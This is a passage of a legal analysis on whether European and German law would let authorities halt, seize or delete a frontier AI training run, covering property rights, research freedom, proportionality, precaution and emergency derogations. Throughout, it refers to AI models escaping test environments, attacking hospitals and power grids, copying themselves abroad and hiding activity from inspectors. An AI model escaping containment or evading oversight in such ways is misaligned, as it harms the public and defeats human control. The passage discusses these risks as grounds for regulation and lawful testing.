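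A developer that has not yet started building is in a much weaker position. In *AmberCore* (2023), Lithuania refused on national-security grounds to let two companies build a data centre. The Strasbourg court held that they had no legitimate expectation of a permit, because the national courts had rejected their reading of the law. A developer that has planned a training run but has no hardware could lose for a similar reason.

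Model weights do not fit neatly into any traditional form of intellectual property. Copyright protects a person's creative choices, whereas a computer calculates weights automatically. Trade-secret law protects weights as long as the developer keeps them secret. This uncertainty should matter little at the European Court of Human Rights, which considers whether an intangible asset gives its holder financial rights and has economic value. The court has accepted trade-mark applications and the exclusive right to use internet domains as possessions, and would very probably accept weights that cost millions of euros to compute. But this would cover the half-trained weights already saved on disk, not the finished model, which the developer only hopes to produce.

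Article 17 of the Charter also protects property and mentions intellectual property. In *Sky Österreich*, the Court of Justice held that Article 17 covers rights with an asset value that give their holder an established legal position, but not "mere commercial interests or opportunities". Sky's broadcasting contract failed this test. Sky had signed it in August 2009, more than a year and a half after the directive limiting what it could charge came into force.

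The Commission could use the same reasoning against a developer that signed its data-centre contracts after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, arguing that the developer bought its computing time knowing that the Commission might restrict its use. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Events of high interest exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (2013) criticised the original reasoning as "a kind of logical inversion", because the Court treated the disputed limit as evidence that Sky had no property right. A developer could also point out that the directive clearly applied to Sky's broadcasts, whereas the parties to a halt case would disagree about whether the Act applies to training. Even if the Commission's argument succeeded, it would not affect the developer's ownership of its machines, because it concerns contracts.

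### Why a pause is usually control of use

The Strasbourg court divides A1P1 into three rules. The first guarantees the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, and judges apply it on its own mainly to interferences that fit neither of the other two. The second sets conditions for depriving someone of a possession. The third allows the state, in the general interest, to control how people use their property. Under all three, the interference must be lawful, serve the public interest and strike a fair balance. The classification still matters because deprivation normally entitles the owner to compensation, while control of use often does not.

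A state can deprive owners of their property without formally transferring ownership. In *Papamichalopoulos* (1993), the Greek navy built a base on private land, and the owners could no longer enter, sell or mortgage their property. The judges treated this as de facto expropriation.

The European Court of Human Rights has treated temporary halts as control of the use of property rather than expropriation. In *Prodisotel S.A.U. and Others v. Spain* (2025), 40 applicants from the Spanish hotel group Meliá claimed €118 million in compensation because Spain had closed their hotels in March 2020. The judges found no expropriation, because the companies had kept their hotels, could have sold them and reopened after the lockdown. The court had also classified a temporary Irish ban on fishing for mussel seed as control of use in 2018.

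The developer in the example order would likewise keep its computers and its saved weights, and could sell either. Its 60-day halt is about as long as the hotels' closure, which lasted from mid-March to 11 May.

### The pandemic closures in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has so far been unreceptive to businesses closed during the pandemic. In *Toromag, S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2022), its first ruling on the Slovak closures, it rejected applications from five owners of fitness centres as an abuse of the right to apply, without deciding the property question. The owners had complained that the public-health authority had no power to close their centres. They had not told the court that they had also gone to Slovakia's Constitutional Court, and four of them had not mentioned receiving state aid.

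The main ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Scheffer and Others v. Slovakia* (2025), because a seven-judge chamber decided it and gave detailed reasons. The case combined 48 applications, mostly from gyms, restaurants and shops. The judges struck out two, rejected 21 because the applicants had concealed state aid, and dismissed the other 25 as manifestly ill-founded. Slovakia admitted that it had interfered with the applicants' property, and the judges classified the closures as control of the use of property. Many of the gyms were shut for about 130 days, more than twice as long as the example halt.

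The judges also doubted the applicants' figures. They thought that the pandemic itself had caused part of the losses, that applicants should measure losses over a longer period, and that it was questionable to claim both operating costs and the revenue those costs would have produced. A halted developer would not face the first objection, because only the order stopped its training run. It would face the other two, especially if it claimed both the cost of idle computers and the sales it expected from the model.

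In May 2026 three judges of the European Court of Human Rights followed *Scheffer* in *Denim Retail S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia*. One applicant, the bookshop chain Panta Rhei, estimated its 2021 lost profits at €3.5 million and had received about €2.2 million in aid. A ski-lift operator had received about €30,000 against an estimated loss of €178,000, yet the judges called both companies' support substantial.

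Panta Rhei also complained of discrimination, because supermarkets had stayed open and, it said, kept selling books. The judges found that the company had not shown that Slovakia treated it differently from other businesses that normally sell books. A developer whose competitor was still training a similar model would have a better comparison, and could combine its property claim with the ban on discrimination in Article 14 of the ECHR.

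All four decisions are final, but similar claims could still arrive because applicants must finish their national lawsuits first. Meliá's companies applied only in August 2024, more than four years after their hotels closed. In *Prodisotel*, *Scheffer* and *Denim Retail*, the judges counted it in the state's favour that the restrictions applied widely and did not target particular businesses. More importantly for a developer, they have not said how they would have treated a closure aimed at one company, such as the example order.

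### Is a training run speech or research?

Article 11 of the Charter and Article 10 of the ECHR protect the freedom to receive and impart information. Companies can rely on both, and the protection extends to technical equipment. In *Autronic* (1990), a Swiss electronics company wanted to demonstrate a satellite dish at a trade fair by showing a Soviet television programme. The authorities refused permission, and the Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10, reasoning that restricting the means of receiving information also restricts the information.

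A developer could argue that a training run is likewise a means of producing speech. But Autronic's dish would have picked up an existing programme, whereas a half-trained model in a closed data centre communicates nothing to the public. The link between training and speech is probably too remote for the argument to succeed on its own. The argument becomes much stronger if the authority forbids the developer to publish its weights or findings, or takes a chatbot offline that people already use. It would also be stronger if officials had stopped the run because they disliked the opinions they expected the model to express.

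Freedom of research is a better fit. Article 13 of the Charter provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", although the official explanations allow the same limits as for freedom of expression. In 2020 the Court of Justice applied Article 13 to Hungarian conditions that prevented the Central European University from continuing to teach its American degrees in Budapest (Case C-66/18). It found that Hungary had violated academic freedom and the freedom to conduct a business, which is also relevant to a developer. That case was simpler than a developer's would be, because a university clearly does research.

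A frontier training run is partly the manufacture of a product and partly an experiment, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models made solely for scientific research and development, while Article 2(8), the exemption discussed earlier, also covers commercial development before release. Qualifying under Article 2(8) therefore does not show that a run is scientific research.

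In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court defines research broadly, as a serious and planned attempt to find the truth, and this can include work in companies. The developer would need to show which questions it meant the run to answer and how it planned to record the results. Experiments on the model's safety would be the easiest part to defend. If the developer had told investors when the model would go on sale, the authority would cite that in court to argue that the run was product development.

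Germany's Basic Law sets no express limits on freedom of research, so an authority can restrict that freedom only to protect another constitutional value. But human life is such a value, and an authority that feared a model was dangerous would cite it. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms even where they restricted research.

### Four measures compared

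The table applies these rights to the example order and to three harsher measures.

| Measure | Property | Freedom to conduct a business | Expression and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day pause | Control of use | Restricted, but not in its essence | Research, if the run has a scientific aim |
| Indefinite ban on training | Usually control of use | Severely restricted; possibly its essence if the company does nothing else | Stronger research claim |
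| Seizure of hardware | Control of use if temporary; possibly deprivation if permanent | Restricted, including work unrelated to the run | Both, if the machines also run a public service or other experiments |
| Deletion of weights | Probably deprivation if no copy survives | Restricted, even if training may resume | Research, if the developer loses its results |

An indefinite ban would not by itself deprive the developer of its property, because the developer could still rent its computers to, for example, a weather forecasting company. It could claim deprivation only if the ban left its assets practically worthless, for instance because the order also prohibited it from selling or using the model weights anywhere.

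If officials seize the hardware, the developer loses the use of its machines as well as the training run. In *Pendov v. Bulgaria* (2020), the police kept a man's server for about seven and a half months while investigating other people. The Strasbourg court found a violation of A1P1, partly because the authorities could have copied the data and returned the machine, which he needed for his work. A developer could make the same complaint if officials removed a whole cluster when they needed only a copy of the weights and logs. The owner of a rented cluster might have a stronger case if the state kept it permanently. The Strasbourg court usually treats confiscation as control of use, but it found a deprivation when Slovenia permanently confiscated a company's lorry that someone else had used to smuggle drugs.

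Deletion is the hardest measure to classify. It destroys the asset, which suggests deprivation. But in *S.A. Bio d'Ardennes v. Belgium* (2019), the Strasbourg court treated the compulsory slaughter of cattle infected with brucellosis as control of use, and an authority could compare a dangerous model to an infected herd. The developer could reply that the farmer had broken animal-health rules while it had broken none, and that the cattle were known to be infected while the danger of its model was disputed. If the developer kept another copy in Texas, it would have lost only some computing time in Germany and could hardly claim deprivation. If the authority demanded the destruction of every copy, the developer should offer to deposit one, encrypted, with a court or a trustee. If the authority agreed, the developer would keep the model, though it would have to give up the deprivation claim.

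## Testing whether the halt was proportionate

Once the developer has shown that the halt restricts one of its rights, the authority has to justify the restriction. Judges in Germany and Luxembourg usually ask four questions, and the developer needs to win on only one. Did the halt pursue a legitimate aim? Was it suitable, meaning it could help achieve that aim? Was it necessary, or would a milder measure have worked equally well? And was the burden on the developer reasonable given the benefit? In property cases, the Strasbourg court moves more quickly to the last question, which it calls the fair balance, and treats the existence of milder measures as one factor in it.

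### How closely judges look

The result depends heavily on how far the judges defer to the authority. Rytter, in the Nordic Journal of European Law, gives four reasons for judges to defer in an emergency: the stakes are high, the authority has to act quickly, protecting the population is the government's first responsibility, and the government has more expertise than a court. The last reason is weaker for an AI halt, because the developer usually knows more about its model than any ministry does. Rytter also argues that judges should defer less on discrimination and fair procedure than on facts and forecasts.

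In technically complex cases, the EU courts look only for manifest errors and do not redo the Commission's assessment. But in *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions. The Commission could therefore lose if it had ignored a test result that favoured the developer.

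Germany's main COVID rulings concerned the "federal emergency brake", a statute that took effect on 23 April 2021. It imposed a night curfew and limited private meetings in districts where weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents, and it closed schools at a higher threshold. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld all three measures in November 2021. Where the science was unsettled, the judges asked only whether parliament's assessment was tenable on the information available at the time.

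A Land that halted a training run would cite these decisions, but they concerned an act of parliament. When an official relies on a general clause in police law, administrative judges decide for themselves whether the facts known at the time amounted to a concrete danger. The evidence that justified the emergency brake might therefore not be enough for the example order.

### The aim and the duty to protect life

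Preventing a model from escaping and attacking hospitals or power grids is plainly a legitimate aim. The authority should define the aim carefully, because judges will measure the halt against it at every later step. A 60-day stop in one German data centre will do very little to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere in the world, but it could completely achieve the narrower aim of stopping this model from escaping from this data centre.

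The authority can also argue that human rights law obliges it to protect life. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. The duty also covers dangerous activities that threaten the public. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities had taken no effective steps to prevent the explosion.

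A German official who ignored a specific warning about a training run could be in a similar position, although the Turkish report described a known physical hazard and predictions about AI are much less certain. The duty does not determine which measure the authority should choose. In *Osman* the court stressed that the police must respect other people's rights when they protect life. The duty therefore gives the aim of the halt more weight, but the authority must still prove the danger and consider milder measures.

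### How much evidence precaution requires

The leading case on uncertain dangers is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), in which the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. Pfizer was the world's only producer. Denmark had banned the product first, relying on a report that acknowledged there was no acute threat to public health. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition then concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. A new study on live rats supplied further evidence that antibiotic resistance could spread. The committee thought the study added nothing new, but the Council banned the product despite the committee's conclusions.

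According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the judges did not require the authority to prove that the risk was real or how serious the harm would be. But the authority could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and it had to obtain a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, that estimated how probable and how serious the harm was. Politicians could then decide what level of risk was acceptable for society, because scientists have no democratic mandate to do so.

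The Council could also depart from its scientific committee's advice if it gave reasons of a comparable scientific level. The judges noted that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, which justified caution even though doctors rarely used the medicines concerned. The Commission could make the same argument about a model that had copied itself to computers around the world.

*Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court of First Instance* argues that the judges applied their own requirements leniently, including the requirement of a thorough risk assessment. A developer should therefore not expect to win just because experts disagree, though it has a better chance if the authority consulted no experts at all. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk from a model. *Pfizer* suggests that the Commission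 would have to answer the panel's arguments in detail if it ordered a halt against the panel's advice.

However large the possible disaster, an authority still needs some evidence that it could happen. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. The judges held that she had to show a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster, even for harm on that scale. An authority halting AI development would need to show considerably more, because it would be restricting someone's rights, whereas she was asking the state for protection.

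The parties could also dispute whether the precautionary principle covers AI at all. Bellenghi notes that it applies to threats to health and the environment but not, for example, to threats to financial stability or energy security. It would fairly easily cover a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not one that might steal data from companies. However, Bellenghi finds that the Court of Justice sometimes reasons with similar caution outside these fields, as when it reviewed the EU's 2015 emergency measures on migration.

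### The stricter test for modified maize

Some laws require more evidence than *Pfizer* did. In 2008 France banned the cultivation of MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised ten years earlier. EU law allowed emergency measures if it was "evident" that an authorised product was likely to pose a serious risk. In *Monsanto* (C-58/10 to C-68/10, 2011), the Court of Justice held that this required new and reliable scientific data establishing a significant risk that clearly endangered health or the environment. The Conseil d'État annulled the French ban that November. France issued another in March 2012, and the Conseil d'État annulled that too in August 2013.

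Italy tried to avoid this test by relying on precaution. In April 2013 it asked the Commission for emergency measures against the same maize, and the Commission replied that it saw no urgency. Italy banned cultivation in July anyway. In September the European Food Safety Authority reported that it had found no new scientific evidence in Italy's documents. Italy prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato and two others for growing the maize, and the Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether precaution alone could justify the ban.

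In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a general principle could not lower the precise threshold the legislature had set for emergency measures. Italy could keep or renew a temporary ban until the EU took its own decision, but only if the risk met that threshold.

A developer could apply this reasoning to the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 of the AI Act requires. The precautionary principle might help the Commission interpret those words, but it could not replace them. The Commission would answer that the maize had already passed an EU safety assessment, whereas no authority approves a frontier model before training. The Court linked the stricter test to authorised products, and GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) explains the judgment the same way. The Commission would therefore probably not need the kind of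 proof that France and Italy lacked. It would still need to evaluate the particular model, because Article 93 requires the concern to arise from an evaluation.

### What incident reports and tests can prove

The incidents of July 2026 help an authority show that the danger is more than hypothetical. But the reports concern particular models in particular environments, so the developer in the example order could reply that another company's model was involved, or that it had since fixed the fault in its own model.

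The authority therefore needs evidence about the halted run. It could test whether the latest saved version of the model can find unknown software flaws and use them to break into a copy of a real network. Success would show that the model can do this, but not that it would do so unprompted. Another experiment could give the model an ordinary task and a way out of its environment, and record whether the model leaves. Engineers would also need to inspect the data centre for outside connections, since even a capable and badly behaved model cannot easily leave computers that have none.

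Nobody can turn these results into a reliable probability of disaster. The judges in *Pfizer* did not ask for a figure, and accepted studies that indicated how resistance might pass from animals to people. An authority should similarly be able to rely on a documented path from the model's abilities to serious harm. The letter in which the AI Security Institute called itself "highly uncertain" would not establish such a path on its own, because it concerned AI in general.

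The developer's own documents may be the authority's best evidence. Suppose the developer's published safety policy promised to pause training if a model reached a certain level in a hacking test, and the halted model had reached it. The developer could hardly argue that a pause was irrational. If the policy required only closer monitoring at that level, it would support the developer's case for a milder measure.

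### Would development simply continue abroad?

The strongest objection to a European halt is that a dangerous model would still appear somewhere else. The British government used this argument in September 2026 when it rejected a proposed power to shut down AI models in an emergency. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC, the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that people could still develop or misuse the models elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the risks of superintelligence, agreed that switching off access would "do little to protect you".

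The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has since made a related point about legislation, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Even campaigners for a pause do not necessarily defend a halt by one country. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* asks for an international agreement and expressly rejects a unilateral halt while other countries race ahead. A developer's lawyer would quote all of these sources to argue against the halt.

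In court, the objection is an attack on the halt's suitability, for which the legal standard is low. A measure need only make a real contribution to solving the problem. The climate cases show how judges treat the argument that one country's contribution is too small to matter. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber found a violation of the right to private and family life by sixteen votes to one, and rejected the "drop in the ocean" argument. It asked whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and did not require proof that they would have prevented it.

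Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had reached a similar conclusion in March 2021. It held that Germany could not escape its responsibility by pointing to other countries' emissions, even though Germany produces about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

The comparison with climate change has limits. Each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, as long as nobody else emits it instead. A halt might not reduce the danger from AI at all if a competitor abroad built an equally dangerous model in the same two months. The climate judgments also relied on a broad scientific consensus and on international agreements under which almost every state had promised to act. No comparable agreement limits the training of AI models. The Grand Chamber left states wide discretion over how to reduce emissions, so a citizen could not use the judgment to demand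 a halt.

The authority's better answer is to keep to the narrow aim. If the danger is that this model will break out of a German data centre and into German hospitals, the halt would remove one source of danger even if a similar run continued in Texas. An authority may likewise close an unsafe chemical plant although others operate elsewhere. The objection is much stronger if the authority relies on a danger that would be equally great wherever someone trained the model.

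The developer also takes a risk by saying that it would move the run abroad itself. If it could copy the saved weights to Texas and resume within a week, the halt would cost it far less than €240 million, apart from the idle German computers. The authority would point this out at the final step of the test. It might also use the statement to justify a surprise order, or one that barred the developer from transferring the weights.

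The authority could, however, stop other runs inside Germany. The EU courts require a measure to pursue its aim consistently, as the Court of Justice held in *Hartlauer* (C-169/07, 2009), a case about Austrian restrictions on dental clinics. Sparing a competitor's run in Germany would therefore weaken both the authority's argument that the halt was suitable and the reasons given in the order.

### Milder measures

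The necessity step is probably the developer's best opportunity, but judges reject an alternative that would be less effective. In the emergency brake decisions, the constitutional judges required an alternative to be clearly as effective in every respect. The Court of Justice was similarly lenient towards the Commission when it upheld the worldwide ban on British beef in 1998. According to Bellenghi, the Court rejected the United Kingdom's proposed alternatives given the seriousness and urgency of the risk.

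*Nordic Info* (C-128/22, 2023) supports the same conclusion. In July 2020 Belgium banned non-essential travel to countries it had classified as red because of COVID-19. Nordic Info, a Belgian travel company, cancelled its summer trips to Sweden when Belgium classified Sweden as red on 12 July. Belgium changed the classification to orange three days later, and the company sued for damages. The Court of Justice held that EU law allowed such a general ban if the rules were clear, non-discriminatory, proportionate and open to challenge in court. It left the final assessment to the Belgian judges but said the ban appeared proportionate. In its view, a state facing a serious health risk did not have to wait until the extent of the danger was fully apparent.

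But even deferential courts have not upheld every measure. In November 2022 Germany's Federal Administrative Court found that a rule in Bavaria's first lockdown, which allowed people to leave home only for a good reason, was disproportionate. Bavaria could have restricted meetings between people, and it had not shown that also forbidding someone to be outdoors alone would add enough to justify the burden. A developer could similarly argue that an authority worried about the use of a finished model should not forbid its training.

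The authority should expect the developer to propose at least these three alternatives:

| Alternative | Effect on the developer | When the authority could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside monitoring of the run | Training continues, with inspectors able to stop it | The model could act faster than the inspectors, or hide what it was doing |
| Compute cap, a limit on the computing power used for training | Training continues up to a level that earlier models reached safely | The run has already passed that level, or new methods make the model dangerous below it |
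| Ban on release only | Training continues, but nobody outside the company may use the model | The danger arises during training, testing or internal use |

The July incidents make the third alternative, a ban on release, the easiest to reject, because the models escaped during testing. But if the authority's main worry was that criminals would misuse a released model, a ban on release would remove most of the danger without stopping the computers. A compute cap would restrict the developer more than a release ban but less than a full halt. If the run reached the cap on day 40, the developer would lose 20 days, or €80 million, rather than the full €240 million.

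Outside monitoring is the hardest to judge. The authority would have to show why inspectors could not stop an escape in time, or why the developer's computers could not run without an internet connection. It might reasonably say that it had no qualified inspectors on the first day, but this explanation would become less convincing every week, especially if the developer had offered to pay for experts from an independent institute. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a milder measure than a halt, an October amendment proposed by the British government that would let it inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. A developer could cite the amendment as evidence that at least one government considers inspection useful, though it would not show that inspection is enough in an emergency.

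The police laws of most German Länder require the authority to accept an alternative measure offered by the addressee of an order if it is equally effective and does not burden the public more. A developer can use this rule by offering its safeguards on the first day of the halt, since the authority then has to accept them or explain why they are inadequate.

### The final balance

If no milder measure would work equally well, judges weigh the halt's burden on the developer against its benefit. The group can easily absorb the €240 million, and the developer can resume from its saved weights. A court would very probably find a first 60-day halt reasonable if the risk to human life was documented. A start-up facing insolvency would have a stronger case, although even its survival would not normally outweigh a danger to life backed by good evidence.

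The public may also lose from a halt, because a delayed model cannot help hospitals or software engineers and might have prevented some of the harm that worries the authority. Smith mentions that in October 2026 researchers used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. The developer could argue that halting its model would leave such flaws open for longer. To persuade a judge, it would need to show that existing models could not do the same work and that it would have made the new one available during those 60 days. If the model was only half-trained, the developer would usually be unable to show the second.

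### From week one to month six

A halt that is proportionate at first can become unlawful without any change in its wording. In the emergency brake decisions, the Federal Constitutional Court said that a later discovery does not make a reasonable forecast unlawful in hindsight. But a measure can become unconstitutional for the future once its original assumptions no longer hold. The longer the measure lasts, the less the state can rely on uncertain forecasts that it could have replaced with better knowledge. The court counted it in the emergency brake's favour that it expired on 30 June 2021, after about ten weeks, and lapsed earlier in districts where infections fell.

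EU food law contains a similar rule, which the Court of Justice quoted in *Fidenato*. Authorities must review precautionary measures within a reasonable period that depends on the kind of risk and on how long scientists need to clarify it. For AI, that period should be short because researchers can run many tests on a saved model within days or weeks, whereas studies of antibiotic resistance may take years.

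The 60-day limit in the example order therefore helps the authority if it uses the time. In the first week, the authority could rely on an incident and a preliminary test. By day 60, a court would expect results from the halted model and a new assessment of monitoring and the compute cap. By day 180, after two renewals, the developer would have lost €720 million, or 2.4% of the group's yearly turnover. If the authority still had only the evidence from the first week, it would probably lose, even if the judges had readily upheld the first order.

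The authority would strengthen its position further by stating in the order what would end the halt early. It could, for instance, promise to lift the halt once independent testers had confirmed that the model could not leave its environment. If the model passed on day 20, the developer would save 40 days, or €160 million. But the authority would then have to make sure that testers were available. A developer that was ready on day 20 but waited until day 60 for an appointment could argue that the last 40 days served no purpose and resulted only from the authority's lack of staff.

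## Suspending human-rights obligations under Article 15 of the ECHR

Article 15 of the ECHR lets a state derogate from, or formally suspend, some of its Convention obligations during a war or another grave emergency. A government that only wanted to halt a training run would gain very little from derogating. It might gain more if it also wanted to detain engineers, search their homes or monitor their messages.

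### Declaring a derogation

Only a state that is party to the ECHR can derogate from it. A German Land would need the federal government to do so, and the European Commission cannot derogate at all. The government notifies the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, usually in a letter that encloses copies of the emergency laws and explains their purpose.

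A government may give notice after the measures begin, but it must not wait too long. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a 12-day delay by Ireland was acceptable, but a three-month delay by Britain in the 1950s was not. A government that ordered a 60-day halt and gave notice only on the last day would risk being found too late. If it gave no official and public notice, it could not rely on Article 15.

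A state cannot derogate from certain rights, including the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. A government could not, for example, punish a developer for training that was legal at the time. A derogation does not affect national constitutions, so the developer could still invoke Germany's Basic Law in a German court.

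If a case reaches Strasbourg, the judges first ask whether the measure complies with the ordinary Convention rights. They examine the derogation only if the measure does not comply.

### A threat to the life of the nation

Article 15 requires a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The Strasbourg court first interpreted these words in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961). Ireland had detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), for about five months without trial. The court held that his detention breached the right to liberty but that Ireland's derogation covered it. It defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. Critics doubted that sporadic IRA raids into Northern Ireland posed such a threat to the Irish state, as Rytter recounts in the Nordic Journal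 of European Law.

The *Greek case* (1969) produced a fuller test. Army officers had seized power in Greece in 1967 and suspended many rights, claiming that the country faced a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Strasbourg court did and had no connection with the EU's Commission. It set four conditions for an emergency:

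- The emergency is actual or imminent.
- Its effects involve the whole nation.
- It threatens the continuance of the community's organised life.
- It is exceptional, in that the normal restrictions the Convention allows for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The commission found that the evidence did not show such an emergency. Later cases relaxed the second condition by accepting derogations for violence in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey. But a derogation for one region applies only there. If Germany derogated for Hesse alone, it could not rely on it to detain an engineer in Berlin.

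Judges rarely reject a government's claim that an emergency exists. Rytter found only one Strasbourg judgment that did so, *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021). Armenia declared an emergency in Yerevan in 2008 after protests over an election turned violent. The court held that the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation. The applicant was a newspaper publisher, so the case also shows that a company can defeat a derogation.

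### Accepting the emergency but not the measure

Even in a real emergency, a state may depart from the Convention only as far as the situation strictly requires. Governments lose more often on this test than on whether an emergency exists.

The best example is *A and Others*, which began in Britain after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government derogated from the right to liberty. Parliament then allowed it to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them, but British suspects who posed a similar threat stayed free. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled on the scheme in December 2004.

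Of the nine judges, only Lord Hoffmann rejected the claim of an emergency. He accepted that terrorists could kill and destroy, but not that they threatened Britain's institutions or its existence as a community. Several others had doubts but deferred to the government. Lord Bingham called the question "pre-eminently political" and thought it would have been irresponsible not to err on the side of safety.

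The government still lost, because the judges found the detention disproportionate and discriminatory. If Britain could manage the threat from its own citizens without detaining them indefinitely, it was hard to see why it had to detain foreigners. Lord Scott thought the minister should at least have to show that monitoring or limits on movement would not be enough.

The Strasbourg court reached the same result in 2009. It called it "striking" that no other state had derogated because of al-Qaeda, but accepted that each government had to assess the danger to its own people. It also noted the London bombings of July 2005, although they happened more than three years after Britain derogated.

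If the government let a competitor's equally dangerous training run continue, a halted developer could make the same argument as the detainees without having to deny that there was an emergency.

### What happened to the COVID derogations

Ten of the Council of Europe's 47 member states derogated because of COVID-19: Albania, Armenia, Estonia, Georgia, Latvia, Moldova, North Macedonia, Romania, San Marino and Serbia (Adamowski, 2026, *Pandemic-Related Cases before the European Court of Human Rights*). Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom imposed severe restrictions without derogating.

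The Strasbourg court has so far avoided ruling on whether these derogations were valid. In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), a member of the European Parliament complained that Romania's lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The court held that the lockdown was not severe enough to do so, and it therefore did not need to examine the derogation. In *Spînu v. Romania* (2022), a prisoner had asked to attend church after the derogation had ended. The court applied only the ordinary rules on freedom of religion and still ruled against him.

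Serbia's derogation looked open to challenge. Serbia declared a state of emergency on 15 March 2020 and notified the Secretary General 22 days later, without saying which rights it was suspending. It reported the individual measures only in October, five months after the emergency had ended. One measure had barred people over 65 in larger towns from leaving home, and the ban was total for the first three days. In *Pešić and Others v. Serbia* (2026), three judges of the European Court of Human Rights found the restrictions on older people proportionate under the ordinary rules, so they did not consider whether the derogation was valid. They left the same question open in *P.D. v. Serbia* (2026) because the applicant, an asylum-seeker confined to her centre, had not first used the available remedy in Serbia's Constitutional Court.

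States that had not derogated also won. In *Scheffer*, Slovakia successfully defended its closures of gyms and shops. Spain won a case over its ban on a May Day convoy in Vigo, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *COVID-19 health crisis* (2024). These cases suggest that a government facing an AI emergency could usually defend its measures without a derogation, at least if it only restricted businesses and movement.

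There is still an argument for derogating. Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog on the court's case law, criticised *Terheş*, arguing that a formal derogation confines exceptional powers to exceptional situations. If courts approve emergency restrictions under the ordinary rules, governments may later cite those rulings in less serious situations. Developers might share this concern, because a judgment upholding a halt under the ordinary property rules would give governments a more useful precedent for the next halt than one that relied on a national emergency.

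### Would an AI emergency qualify?

If a model had escaped and was shutting down power stations and hospital networks across Germany, a court would very probably accept that there was an emergency. The danger would be actual, and a long enough loss of electricity and hospital care would threaten the organised life of the country. The incidents of July 2026 would not come close to this threshold, because the models attacked a few organisations without endangering the functioning of a state.

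An emergency caused by one model would not automatically justify halting another. When the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a measure was "strictly required", it considers, among other factors, how the individual case is connected to the derogation. If the escaped model belonged to a competitor, the government would have to explain why stopping the developer's training run would help. For example, the half-trained model might have the same fault, or the attacker might be using the developer's computers.

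A derogation would be harder to justify if it rested on a forecast that a training run will produce a model nobody can control. The government would rely on *A and Others*, in which the Strasbourg court said that a state need not wait for disaster before derogating. Al-Qaeda had not yet carried out a major attack in Britain when the government derogated in that case. The argument is stronger for a model that could copy itself to computers abroad, because it might be impossible to stop by the time the danger became visible.

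The developer could reply that al-Qaeda had just killed thousands of people and wanted to kill more, whereas no AI model has caused a national emergency. The word "imminent" must also put some limit on how far away the emergency can be, and the AI Security Institute's letter did not describe a particular disaster in the coming weeks. The *Greek case* supports the developer on this point, because the officers had also justified their measures by predicting a catastrophe that they could not prove.

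The government would have a better chance if the latest saved version of the halted model had repeatedly broken out of its test environment and could disable a power grid's control systems, and if training had been a few weeks from completion. Judges would look mainly at what the government knew when it derogated, but they could also consider later information. If tests on day 20 showed that the model could not escape, the developer should submit the results to the court.

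The government would still have to meet the fourth condition from the *Greek case* by showing that the measures the Convention normally permits are plainly inadequate. Those measures already include stopping a dangerous activity. If officials can remove the danger by sealing one data centre, normal measures are not plainly inadequate, and the government has no need to derogate. A derogation makes more sense when the government does not know where the model is or who is running it.

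### What a derogation would add to a halt

A1P1 already lets a state control the use of property in the general interest. Rytter considers the "strictly required" test essentially the same as the ordinary requirement that a measure be necessary and proportionate. A government that derogated to defend the example order would therefore have to prove a national emergency and then face much the same question about the halt itself. The possible gains lie in other measures:

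| Measure | Under the ordinary rules | What a derogation might add |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the run | Lawful if proportionate | Very little |
| Detaining an engineer who might restart it | Only on the grounds listed in Article 5, with access to a judge | A longer wait before the engineer sees a judge |
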